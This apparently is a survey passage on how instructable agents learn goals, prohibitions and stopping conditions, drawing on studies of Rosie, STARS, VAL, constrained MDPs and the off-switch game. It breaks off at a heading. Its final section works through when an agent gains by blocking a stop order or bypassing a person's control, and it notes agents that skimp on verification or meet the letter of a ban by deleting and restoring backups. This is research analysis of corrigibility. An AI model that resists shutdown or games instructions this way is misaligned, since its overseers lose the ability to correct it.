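A year earlier, Mohan, Kirk and colleagues (2015) reported in *Agent Requirements for Effective and Efficient Task-Oriented Dialog* that Rosie could answer questions about what it saw but could not yet describe the goal of a task it had learned. An instructor then had to judge its understanding from its behaviour.

Reading a goal back has limits. The instructor has to notice what is missing from a sentence, which is harder than spotting something wrong in it, and the sentence gets longer as the goal does. She and the agent also have to mean the same thing by the words. If Rosie has learned too broad a region of colours for "blue", its report will sound correct even though the goal is wrong.

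Once Rosie has stored the goal, it doesn't need to repeat the steps of the lesson. If it has learned to move a block to an open location and the instructor now wants the block in the closed pantry, it can work out that it must open the door first.

Kirk and colleagues also compared stating the goal with dictating the steps on five household tasks, letting Rosie search up to two actions ahead. Stating the goal took fewer words for discarding or moving an object, but dictating the steps took fewer for cooking a steak or setting a table, where the goal takes long to describe and the solution is hard to find. With unlimited search, stating the goal would always have taken fewer words, but search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. The comparison assumed perfect instruction, so it measures how efficiently people could teach Rosie, not how often they would succeed.

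### Letting a language model propose the goal

Rosie had to ask where a soda can or a mug belongs, which most people would find obvious. A language model can often supply the answer because it was trained on a great deal of text about kitchens. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) combined a model's responses with human instruction and the agent's own search to teach a simulated office robot. The model often suggested goals that the robot could not use, and a person had to make many corrections.

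In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) moved much of that correcting from the instructor to the agent. Their method, STARS, replaces the instructor's answer to "What is the goal?" For each object, OpenAI's GPT-3 generates several possible goals. The agent then simulates using each one to check whether it can parse the sentence, see every object mentioned, and do what the goal requires. If GPT-3 suggests putting the dish rack in a cabinet, the agent replies that the rack is not grabbable and requests new suggestions. Finally, GPT-4 picks the most reasonable of the goals that pass.

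In the version with human oversight, the agent asks the user to confirm its chosen goal with a yes or no. For a mug in the dish rack, it might ask, "Should the mug be in the cupboard, with the cupboard closed?" If she says no, the agent proposes another goal. She describes the goal herself only if she has rejected all of the agent's proposals.

Kirk and colleagues tested STARS on three tasks in a simulated kitchen and office. They compared it with the older approach, in which the agent filled in a prompt template and did not check the model's answers.

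| Task | Completed without oversight, templates | Completed without oversight, STARS | Human words for 100%, templates | Human words for 100%, STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen (35 objects) | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries (15 objects) | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organise the office (12 objects) | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

Many of the remaining words only set the task. In the kitchen, the user needed 14 instructions and 76 words to say what she wanted tidied, even when nobody checked the goals. Checking the goals added 51 one-word answers, each "yes" or "no", in the kitchen and 16 for the groceries. In the office, it added 16 instructions totalling 32 words, which fits 15 one-word answers and one goal that the user had to describe herself. On a second attempt, the agent completed all three tasks after a two-word command, without using the language model or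 asking anything.

The agent's checks on the model's suggestions accounted for most of the improvement in task completion. In the kitchen, over 70% of the suggestions were unusable, and only 13% were both usable and what the user wanted. In the office, 85% were unusable. Generating more suggestions without checking them did not improve completion on any of the tasks. However, the checks increased the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) from about 41,000 to 140,000 for the kitchen.

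The kitchen result also shows that a language model lacks some of the information needed to choose the goal a particular user wants. Every goal that STARS used there was reasonable for some user, but nearly a quarter of the outcomes were not what this user wanted. The agent could not distinguish a dirty mug from a clean one, and the model had not been told that dishes on the table counted as dirty. When the researchers supplied that context, completion rose to 92.5%. Other missing information is a matter of taste, such as whether cereal belongs in the cupboard or the pantry, and only the user can provide it.

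Most of these figures come from one run per condition, although ten runs of STARS without oversight gave very similar results. The researchers also fixed the right outcome for every object in advance, so the experiment can't show how carefully a real person would read the fiftieth yes-or-no question.

*Tru-POMDP* (2025) considers several possible goals at once. A language model pairs the objects an instruction might refer to with the places they might belong, and the planner takes account of goals it has already tried and found wrong. Trying a wrong goal in a kitchen usually means moving a cup twice, but on the shared drive it could mean losing the backups, so it would be safer to ask first there.

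Language models can supply a specification of the problem as well as the goal. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) had a model turn an ordinary description of a type of problem into a semi-formal specification for a reasoning system, which people generally have to write by hand.

### Letting a language model interpret the instructor

Language models can also help with Rosie's limited English. When an instructor started to teach Rosie Tic-Tac-Toe, it asked her, "What are the verb and parameter arguments associated with this action?" Lawley and MacLellan (2023) give this as an example of a system that works only for people who know its peculiar phrasing. Their system, VAL (Verbal Apprentice Learner), lets people talk more freely.

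When a user tells VAL to cook an onion, it asks, "How do I cook an onion?" The user might tell it to get an onion, put it in the pot and turn the pot on. VAL then asks how to get an onion, and the user says to go to the onion and press the space bar. VAL can already move and press the space bar, so it stops asking. It stores "cook" as a tree of smaller tasks that ends in these two basic actions.

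A conventional algorithm directs this process and uses GPT models only for narrow language tasks. One call splits a command into steps, another matches each step to a known action, and a third identifies which objects the user means. When VAL learns a new task, another call identifies which details can vary, so that a task taught with onions should also work with tomatoes. Lawley and MacLellan found that a model left to do the whole job often produced actions that don't exist in the game, such as washing a knife.

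In *Interactive Learning of Hierarchical Tasks from Dialog with GPT*, Lawley and MacLellan (2023) compared an earlier version with a similar system built on a conventional parser and found that the earlier version tolerated much more variation in wording.

In the main study, twelve people tried to teach VAL to make onion soup in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Nine got it to complete every stage, two got it to cook the soup but not to serve it, and one didn't get it to complete any stage. Software crashes stopped two of the three who failed. Two participants began with "I want to teach you to…", which VAL interpreted as a request to perform an action called "teach".

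Participants approved 93% of VAL's divisions into steps and 88% of its choices of objects. They approved 82% of its matches to known actions with GPT-3.5 and 97% with GPT-4. These rates are high for single decisions, but a lesson contains many. If the errors were independent, even with the higher matching rate VAL would get all three decisions right on only about 79% of one-step commands (0.93 × 0.97 × 0.88), and its chance of handling five such commands without an error would be less than a third.

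VAL therefore asked users to confirm its decisions, which they found tedious. In *Improving Interface Design in Interactive Task Learning for Hierarchical Tasks*, Zhou and MacLellan (2024) counted an average of 45 confirmations in the logs for making the soup. Users also often noticed a mistake late and then had to undo the correct instructions that followed it. Zhou and MacLellan propose fewer confirmations and a display of the task tree that users can edit directly. Lawley and MacLellan estimate that an automatic check could remove about 80% of the confirmations for matching actions, with hardly any more errors.

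Unlike Rosie and STARS, VAL in this study learned only how a task breaks down into steps. It had no description of the finished soup to check its work against.

Later work has widened the range of things people can teach. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) notes that systems such as VAL don't usually learn from continuous physical movement or reason about coordination and timing when several participants act together. To address this, it uses demonstrations that the teacher narrates.

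Nwankwo and colleagues tested whether their robot, which can suggest changes to a plan, would remember what it had learned. They taught it that "patrol now" means going between the corridor and the kitchen, gave it several unrelated tasks, and then repeated the command. Their system includes a safeguard to stop later learning from overwriting earlier lessons.

### How far the results reach

Rosie's 2016 goal-learning method could learn only goals that describe a final state, so it could not learn patrolling. It also could not learn that either of two outcomes was acceptable. It could not learn from a demonstration alone that something must not be true, such as a red block being on a blue one, although an instructor could say so when describing a game.

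Language models have relaxed the restrictions on wording more for VAL than for STARS. Mohan and colleagues describe a small, hand-built grammar that let Rosie learn new words but not new kinds of sentence. STARS still runs every proposed goal through the agent's parser and rejects those it can't interpret, so the language model has to use wording the agent can parse.

The experiments also made perception easy. Rosie's tabletop world consisted of foam blocks and named regions, with a simulated pantry door. STARS ran entirely in simulation, and VAL chose from a list of known objects in its game. An agent in a real kitchen might have the correct goal for dirty mugs and still put a clean mug in the dishwasher, mistaking it for a dirty one.

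Few people outside the research teams have taught these systems. All twelve of VAL's participants came from university communities and had at least "a lot" of programming experience, so their success does not show that people who can't program could do the same. The tasks were also small. Lawley and MacLellan say their study shows VAL handling about ten actions, and they expect it to choose the wrong action more often as that number grows.

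Demonstrations teach prohibitions poorly, even with perfect perception and a skilled instructor. If the administrator showed her assistant the shared drive before and after a clean-up, Rosie's algorithm would leave the backups out of the goal because they are the same in both states, as it left out the two smaller blocks in the Tower of Hanoi. If the assistant reads its hypothesis back, she can tell it to attend to the backups. But that only adds a condition on the drive's final state, which an assistant could still meet by deleting the backups and then restoring them.

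## How does an agent learn what it must not do?

A prohibition usually limits how an agent may reach the end state that its goal condition describes. The agent therefore has to learn which paths to avoid, including some that lead to a good result, such as deleting the backups and then restoring them.

### Four kinds of prohibition

An instructor who says "don't" may be forbidding an action, a state, an order of actions, or a change to some feature of the world.

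| Prohibition | On the shared drive | For a robot | What the agent has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Never use the permanent-delete command | Never grab a person | The action it is about to take |
| Forbidden state | Never let free space fall below 5 GB | Never be within two steps of water | The situation the action would produce |
| Forbidden order | Never delete a video before copying it to the archive | Never walk on water after walking on grass | The action and what came before it |
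| Unchanged feature | Leave the backups as they are | Leave the carpet clean | How the situation would differ from the start |

The same words can express more than one kind of prohibition. If "Don't touch the backups" only forbids the assistant to delete backups itself, it may still run a clean-up program that deletes them as a by-product. If the instruction means that the backups must stay unchanged, running that program is also forbidden.

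Laird and colleagues include illegal states and constraints on sequences of operators among the parts of a problem space that an instructor may have to teach. Constraints on sequences are more general. *From Text to Trajectory*, a 2024 paper on written constraints, points out that any ban on a single state can be rewritten as a ban on a whole trajectory, meaning the agent's series of states and actions. The reverse works only if each state's description includes enough history.

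### A limit instead of a price

A penalty only puts a price on breaking a ban. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the ban separate from the reward. It has a reward function R and a cost function C, which is zero for permitted steps and positive for violations. The agent looks for the policy that does the following:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, γ is the discount factor, E is the average over chance events, and d is the limit on expected cost. The ban is strict when d = 0, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if the policy has no chance of a violation.

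Under the drive's original reward function, the intended plan scores 208 and emptying the drive scores 357. If deleting the backups has a cost of 1, without discounting, and d = 0, the agent has to choose the intended plan, however large the backups grow.

If d = 0.1, however, the agent can empty the drive in one run out of ten and follow the intended plan in the other nine, which raises its average score to 222.9. An agent that maximises reward will use its whole allowance if doing so increases its reward. The limit also has to allow for accidents. If every clean-up carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of deleting the backups by mistake, d = 0 rules out every clean-up, and the designer needs to set d = 0.001 for the agent to do any work.

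Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that large penalties can destabilise training and produce an agent that refuses to move, which is a practical reason to prefer limits. But a constrained formulation doesn't supply the cost function, so someone still has to tell the agent what counts as a violation.

### What demonstrations leave out

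A demonstration that omits an action is weak evidence that the action is banned, because the teacher may not have needed to do it. Suppose the administrator would delete some backups in one clean-up out of ten if that were allowed. The chance of seeing no such deletion in ten demonstrations is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An assistant that started with even odds on whether backups are off limits would be only 74% sure that they are after watching all ten. The teacher can remove this doubt by stating the ban, because speech can refer to an action that nobody has performed.

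Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions, and they learn mostly by imitating demonstrations. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) note in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that such a model may not learn to avoid a danger missing from its demonstrations. It may also ignore a spoken warning if its training contained nothing similar. To test whether other models could recognise violations, they built a collection of 5,000 robot runs and deliberately included enough unsafe behaviour that 88.6% of the runs contain at least one violation.

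### Stating a ban in advance

*Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (Connell, 2019) describes ALIA, a system that lets a user program a small forklift robot by talking to it. In one example, the user tells the robot never to grab a person and to say "I'm not allowed to" instead.

ALIA handles every command in three stages: preparation, action and tidying up. During preparation, it runs every stored rule that matches the command. The ban becomes one of these rules. If the command is to grab a person, the rule makes the robot speak the refusal and then makes the command fail. This check happens before the robot chooses how to grab, so it also applies to any grabbing method the robot is taught later.

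A ban also has to apply when a command uses different words from the ban. In Connell's demonstration, the user tells ALIA that girls are people and that Mary is a girl, then says, "Grab Mary." ALIA works out that Mary is a person and refuses. The user had to supply these facts because ALIA could not reliably recognise people. ALIA also limits deduction to two steps to prevent runaway reasoning, so a ban could miss a case that takes more steps to work out.

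Bans can depend on who gives the command. ALIA records the source of each command before acting on it, so a user can tell the robot to refuse orders from Rick and accept them from everyone else. Connell shows all this in a video but reports no measurements. The ban covers only grabbing, so a robot that drove into Mary would not have broken it. To protect her from collisions, the user would have to forbid a state, such as being too close to a person.

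### Turning free text into constraints

ALIA understands only sentences that fit its grammar. Yang and colleagues wanted an agent to follow bans in people's own words, so they collected 984 from crowd workers for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. In the grid world, the agent collects balls, boxes and keys while avoiding lava, water or grass. Some bans set a minimum distance, and others forbid one surface after the agent has walked on another. A third group limits how many times the agent may do something. For example, one worker wrote that the agent has special shoes for walking on lava but can use them only five times.

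The agent has two parts, an interpreter and a policy network. The interpreter reads the sentence that states a ban, marks the forbidden squares in the agent's view and predicts how many violations the sentence allows. If the ban is on doing things in a certain order, the interpreter also keeps a record of where the agent has been. The policy network uses the marked map to choose actions. This split makes it possible to tell a misunderstanding, where the interpreter marks the wrong squares, from a failure to comply, where the policy enters squares that were marked correctly. It also lets the agent handle several bans at once by adding their maps together.

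Yang and colleagues tested the agent with new sentences and a new reward function, in which a key was worth -3 points instead of 3. The agent generally earned more reward and broke fewer bans than one with a single network that received both the text and the view. It earned up to 11 times the reward of the comparison methods and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. Even so, the researchers considered the benchmark far from solved, particularly for complex bans and tasks that need planning or memory.

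The interpreter also had to learn from labelled violations, which the researchers collected by letting an agent wander at random. An agent had to walk on simulated lava before the interpreter could learn what a rule against lava prohibited. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) avoided the need for these labels by using language models to predict violations. The models sometimes classified risky but permitted actions as violations, which made the agent more cautious than necessary.

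More recent systems often leave the robot's planner unchanged and add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes one for robots that move around buildings. When a user says "Do not go under tables," a language model fills in a form with the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep and any speed limits. If an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another, the model is prompted to ask for clarification. The robot locates the object with its camera, and the filter simulates where the planned movement would lead. If the predicted path keeps a safe enough margin, the movement goes ahead; otherwise, the robot switches to a safer movement.

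Users can read the completed form and add a ban while the robot is running. The form has no field for a forbidden order, but Feng and colleagues say designers can add fields. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on real robots and report that it enforced a wide range of instructions. They offer no formal guarantee, because the filter checks only a short way ahead and tries a random sample of movements. An earlier system, described in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), could also add a newly mentioned hazard, such as a coffee spill, to the robot's forbidden areas during operation.

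Tabbara and colleagues don't use the form. Their filter is a learned function that takes the scene, the text of the ban and a proposed action, and scores the action on whether it could lead to a violation. If the score is too low, the filter searches for a similar action that scores better. It reduced violations in picking and placing objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks, but it only partly handled bans that it hadn't seen in training. The user also has no completed form to check, so she has to judge from the robot's behaviour whether the filter is applying the ban as she meant it.

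### Learning a rule from a mistake

Instructors often don't think of a rule until someone breaks it. *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that learns prohibitions from what the teacher says when it breaks them.

The agent has to stack ten coloured blocks in a single tower. It knows that the tower may be subject to rules but not what they are, and it knows no colour words. When it makes a mistake, the teacher might say, "No, put red blocks on blue blocks." This sounds like an instruction, but it rules out certain towers, and it can mean either of two things:

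1. Every red block must be on a blue block. A red block on a green one breaks this rule.
2. Every blue block must have a red block on it. A green block on a blue one breaks this rule.

The teacher speaks up as soon as the agent can no longer finish a correct tower by adding blocks. If the top two blocks break the rule, the teacher points at the tower. If the tower is still legal but a block on the table can no longer be placed legally, the teacher points at that block. The agent can therefore learn that a move was wrong even when the tower doesn't break a rule yet.

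Suppose the teacher points at the tower. Under the first meaning, the top block must be red and the one below it must not be blue. Under the second, the top block must not be red and the one below it must be blue. From earlier lessons, the agent might estimate a 90% chance that the top block is red and a 20% chance that the lower one is blue. The first meaning then gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the first is about 97% likely. The agent adds the first rule to its goal. It also treats the top block as a probable example of red, which helps it recognise red next time. Before the agent has learned any colours, the two meanings are equally likely.

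Appelgren and Lascarides compared this agent with two others on four sets of rules, each with 50 starting arrangements of blocks. One learned nothing from one arrangement to the next. The other used the teacher's "no" and pointing but ignored the rest of the sentence. The agent that used language made the fewest mistakes on all four sets, and on most of them it eventually made almost none. The agent that used only "no" and pointing did so only when there was a single rule. By then it had collected 25 rules about unnamed colours, whereas the agent that used language had learned the one correct rule.

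Language helped most when several rules mentioned red, because the agent could reuse what it had learned about that colour. It helped much less when three rules involved six different colours. Learning the colours took up most of the effort, so an agent that already knew them would probably need fewer corrections.

The teacher was a program that never made a mistake and caught every mistake the agent made. The simulation also put the blocks back after each correction. This method suits tasks where the instructor can undo an error. If the administrator can't recover deleted files, she needs the assistant to learn the rule before it deletes the backups.

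### Asking about side effects

An agent can also ask before it changes anything. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. Features the agent knows it may change are free, those it knows it may not change are locked, and the rest are unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. Its plan must have no chance of reaching a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed, which is the constrained form with d = 0.

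In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes that might contain something fragile. The detour and the times below are invented for illustration.

| Route to the switch | Unknown features it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 6 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1, door 2 | 10 |
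| Past box 2 | Box 2, door 2 | 11 |
| Around the boxes | Door 2 | 14 |
| Long detour | None | 20 |

The robot first finds the features worth asking about. It plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, and the best route crosses the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet locked, and the new best route involves box 1 and door 2. When box 1 is locked as well, the best route involves box 2. The building's third box and third door never appear in a best route, so the robot never needs to ask about them. There are 16 ways to lock some, all or none of the four relevant features, but the robot has to make a new plan for only five of them, because locking a feature that the current best route leaves alone doesn't change the route.

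Suppose the robot may interrupt the user once and ask about two features. For each pair, it finds the case in which it would lose the most time compared with asking about a different pair. If it asks about the carpet and door 2, the worst case is that the carpet is locked while door 2 and box 1 are free. The robot would then take 14 minutes, 4 more than if it had asked about box 1 and door 2. If it asks about box 1 and door 2, the worst case is that only the carpet is free. It would then take 20 minutes instead of 6, a loss of 14. Every other pair has a worst-case loss of at least 10 minutes, so the robot asks about the carpet and door 2. This rule, called minimax regret, is one of several ways to choose a question.

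Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random arrangements of ten carpets on a simulated floor. Its questions matched those found by exhaustive search and took less computation to find. A simpler method, which picks features greedily, did nearly as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets or almost all of them. The original method's advantage over the greedy one was largest when the robot could ask about four of the ten relevant carpets.

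These results depend on the robot knowing exactly what each action will change. They also assume that an answer about one feature gives no information about the others, whereas a person who objects to a dirty carpet in one room probably objects to one in the next. The experiment scored the questions by worst-case regret and involved no human users.

### What silence should mean

An instructor will leave most things unmentioned, however many bans she states. The tower-building agent starts by assuming that there are no rules about colour, so it treats what is unmentioned as allowed. Zhang and colleagues' robot treats it as forbidden. The administrator's instructions for the shared drive support both readings. "Caches and old videos" lists what the assistant may delete, which suggests that everything else is off limits. "Don't touch the backups" lists an exception, which suggests that everything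 else may be deleted. If the drive also held a folder of contracts, the assistant could delete it under the second reading but not under the first.

An agent that treats silence as permission works quickly and asks few questions, but its instructor may learn of a missing rule only after the agent has broken it. Treating silence as prohibition causes delays and more questions. Suppose avoiding a carpet adds 14 minutes to a robot's task, and there is a 5% chance that the carpet's owner would mind the robot crossing it. Crossing without permission is the better default only if the possible harm is less bad than a 280-minute delay (14 ÷ 0.05). That might be true for a carpet, but losing the only copy of a contract would usually be worse than such a delay.

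Under the cautious default, an agent may also have no permitted way to do its job. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot in this position, which asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user. Suppose two routes cross the same carpet and then go through different doors. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that it is allowed to cross the carpet and a 60% chance for each door. If it asks about the carpet first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. If it always asks about the feature most likely to be allowed, it starts with a door and needs 2.24.

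Even a cautious default protects only the features on the agent's list. If the list covers doors but not the cat, the robot may leave a door open with the owner's permission and let the cat out. Making the list longer gives the agent more to ask about. The agent also has to exempt some changes from the start, such as changes in its own position, because it can't do anything without making them.

Some recent systems try to infer prohibitions nobody has stated. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a robot that infers safety constraints from its camera images and enforces them as it moves. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that keeps a written collection of safety rules, covering hazards such as handling liquids near electronic devices. The system selects the relevant rules before it plans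 a task and adds new ones as it identifies them. Such inference works best for dangers that most people would recognise. A robot can't use it to learn that a particular box contains something fragile if only the owner knows that.

The default can also depend on whether the agent can undo the change. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating some features as revertible, so that the robot may open a door without asking if it closes the door before the task ends. But if the assistant applied the same default to files, it could delete the backups and restore them an hour later, so the administrator would still need to tell it to leave them alone.

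## How does an agent learn when to stop?

The administrator told her assistant to stop once 200 GB was free, but reaching the goal is only one of four ways the job can end. Each requires a different check, so an agent can handle one correctly and still miss another.

| Ending | What the administrator might say | What the ending depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | "Stop once 200 GB is free" | The assistant measures the free space correctly |
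| Task failed | "If the caches and videos aren't enough, stop and tell me" | The assistant recognises that it has no permitted step left |
| Limit reached | "Stop at noon, whatever happens" | A clock |
| Order to stop | "Stop" | The message arrives in time and the assistant obeys it |

Instructors easily forget to tell an agent to stop if it can't reach the goal. If the caches and videos together hold less than 200 GB, an assistant that knows only the goal will still be short after clearing both, with only the backups left to delete. A limit requires the least understanding from the agent, because a timer can enforce it, but reaching the limit doesn't show whether the work is finished.

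### Reaching, keeping and following

"Free 200 GB" and "Keep 200 GB free" describe the same condition, but only the first job ends when the condition becomes true. The second is a maintenance task. The assistant has to keep watching the drive and clear more space whenever it fills up, so the administrator needs to say separately when to stop, for example "until we move to the new server". A procedure ends after its last step, whatever state the world is in.

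*Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks* (Mininger and Laird, 2018) extended the instructable robot Rosie so that it could learn procedures as well as goals. One example is a patrol, in which the robot drives to the copy room and then to the main office. No final state describes this task, because if the goal were to be in the main office, a robot that started there would have finished before it moved.

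An ordered list of subgoals replaced Rosie's single goal. A subgoal can be a set of predicates, such as the package being in David's hands, or a subtask to perform, such as going to the copy room. Rosie detects from its view of the world when the predicates are true. A subtask has no such test, so Rosie marks it as satisfied after performing it. The task ends when the last subgoal is satisfied.

To teach a tour, the instructor says, "Lead a tour," and Rosie asks for the goal or the first subtask. The instructor tells it to go to the main office, announce the room, go to the copy room and explain that people can print there. After each step, Rosie asks what to do next, until the instructor says, "You are done." Rosie goes backwards through the four steps and tries to explain how each one helped reach the goal. Because the tour has no goal, each explanation fails, and Rosie instead adds the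 step to the front of its list of subgoals. The next time, it performs all four steps and stops without being told.

Rosie can deliver a package to David and stop without being told "You are done." The instructor says that the goal is for David to be holding the package, and Rosie stops when he is. For this lesson, Mininger and Laird removed Rosie's knowledge of what picking something up achieves, so the instructor had to supply that step. Rosie learned a fixed first step followed by a search for David, and the task still ended in a state it could detect.

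It is easy to teach an agent to stop at the end of a procedure, but reaching the end only shows that the agent went through the steps. Rosie would complete the tour even if the visitors had left after the first room. An instructor could instead define the goal as the visitors having heard about both rooms in the right order. But Rosie would then have to keep track of what people had been told, and someone without training would struggle to describe such a goal.

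The patrol in this system is a finite route. Rosie could not learn loops, so an instructor could not tell it to keep patrolling until six o'clock. Mininger and Laird also list maintaining a condition, preventing an event and maximising a quantity among the tasks it could not handle.

### One reward, two jobs

When a reward function defines a task, the termination condition alone can determine whether the agent has to reach a state or maintain it. In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues represent a task as a reward function and add termination conditions if the task has a goal. For the command "take the blue chair to the yellow room", their simulated robot earns 1 for any action that leaves the chair in that room and 0 for any other, and the task ends when the chair is there.

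Without the termination condition, the same reward function would describe the job of keeping the blue chair in the yellow room. The robot would earn another point for every step the chair stayed there, and if someone took the chair away, the robot would have a reason to bring it back.

The robot has a list of possible tasks and works out which one the trainer means from her command and from the rewards and punishments she gives as it acts. When it reaches the end of the task it considers most likely, it keeps choosing a do-nothing action until she ends the session. This gives her a chance to correct it if it has stopped too early.

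Suppose the robot gives a 60% probability to "go to the yellow room" and 40% to "take the chair there". It enters the room without the chair and stands still, and the trainer punishes it. The experiment's settings make her nine times as likely to punish a wrong action as a right one, so the punishment raises the probability of the chair task to 86% (0.4 × 9 divided by 0.4 × 9 + 0.6), and the robot goes to get the chair. If she says nothing, the probabilities stay the same, because the settings make her equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions. MacGlashan and colleagues call their results preliminary, since the only trainer was one of the researchers.

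### How much is enough?

An agent can know the right goal and still misjudge whether it has reached it. An agent asked to free disk space may move files to the recycle bin, which can look like progress without freeing any space. Agents also tend to test whatever is easiest to test. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess program written by ChatDev, a team of language-model agents with different roles. The code compiled and passed the team's review, but it failed when it ran because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess.

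"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" reports that agents assigned to check other agents' work often looked only at whether the code compiled or contained leftover "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for a thorough check. Adding a check that the program met the overall objective improved ChatDev's success on a set of programming tasks by 15.6%, with the same language model.

Some instructions, such as "Tidy up the shared drive", don't define when the task is finished. The agent has to decide how tidy is enough, and unless it asks the administrator first, she finds out what it decided only when it stops. Similarly, if the agent is looking for the best solution to a problem and can't tell whether a better one exists, a time limit or the administrator's approval has to end the search.

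### Stopping too early or too late

Cemri and colleagues measured how often such mistakes appear in teams of language-model agents. They collected 1,642 run records from seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. In 12.4% of the recorded failures, an agent did not recognise that the task was complete; in 6.2%, a run ended too early; and in 15.7%, an agent repeated steps. OpenAI's o1 model assigned most of the labels, and its labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a test sample.

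Some of these failures came from how the team was organised. One system, AppWorld, often ended tasks too early. Cemri and colleagues suggest this may be because it had no predefined workflow, which made the end of a task less obvious. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a conversation before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say improved the success rate by 9.4%.

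The percentages are probably out of date, because most of the runs used models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and much stronger models have appeared since. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, still relies on this study for its account of how agent teams end their tasks. A newer classification, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), includes a related error, in which an agent submits its result while one of its requests is outstanding.

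### Why would an agent let itself be stopped?

An order to stop overrides the agent's judgement about whether to continue, and a fixed reward function can give the agent a reason to resist the order. Under the administrator's original reward function, an assistant that has deleted the caches has 119 points and will have 208 once it has deleted the videos. If it could block an order to stop at this point, it would score 89 points more by doing so and deleting the videos.

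Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study an agent that instead tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. The agent is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be negative, and it has three options:

1. Act at once, bypassing her control. The result is worth U.
2. Switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
3. Propose the action and wait. She either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

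The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here p(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and E is the average over the agent's beliefs about U. The agent should wait when Δ is positive.

Suppose the assistant is about to delete the old videos. It assigns an 80% chance to the deletion being worth 10 to the administrator, and a 20% chance to it being worth −30 because someone still needs them. Deleting them at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the assistant waits for her decision and she always decides correctly, the videos are deleted only when that is useful, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The gain of 6 is the expected harm she prevents.

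She may also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not the deletion is useful, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 6e, or 8 − 14e. That is more than 2 only if e is below about 43%. The more confident the assistant is, the fewer mistakes it takes to remove the gain:

| Chance that deleting is worth 10 (otherwise −30) | Value of deleting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
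|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that is certain what a person wants gains nothing by waiting for her decision, and if she might make even one mistake, it does better to act at once. This is a serious problem if the agent's certainty is misplaced. But deferring to a person isn't always right either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In their model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but how much the agent gains by deferring still depends on how its uncertainty compares with the person's reliability.

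Waiting can help the agent only if the person's decision to press the switch depends on what the action is worth to her. If she pressed it at random, waiting could never be better than the better of the agent's other two options.

An agent can also be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies produces less value for the person, and that the loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly finds that a robot that is too uncertain will defer so much that it is of little use. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, from which the robot estimates what she values. If she isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain about what she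 values, and even then it may not.

The original game covers a single decision, there is no penalty for waiting, and the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. If there were another source, the agent might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The result applies only to an agent that tries to benefit the person and calculates correctly. A language-model agent may read an instruction to wait and still go ahead.

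### When the order doesn't work

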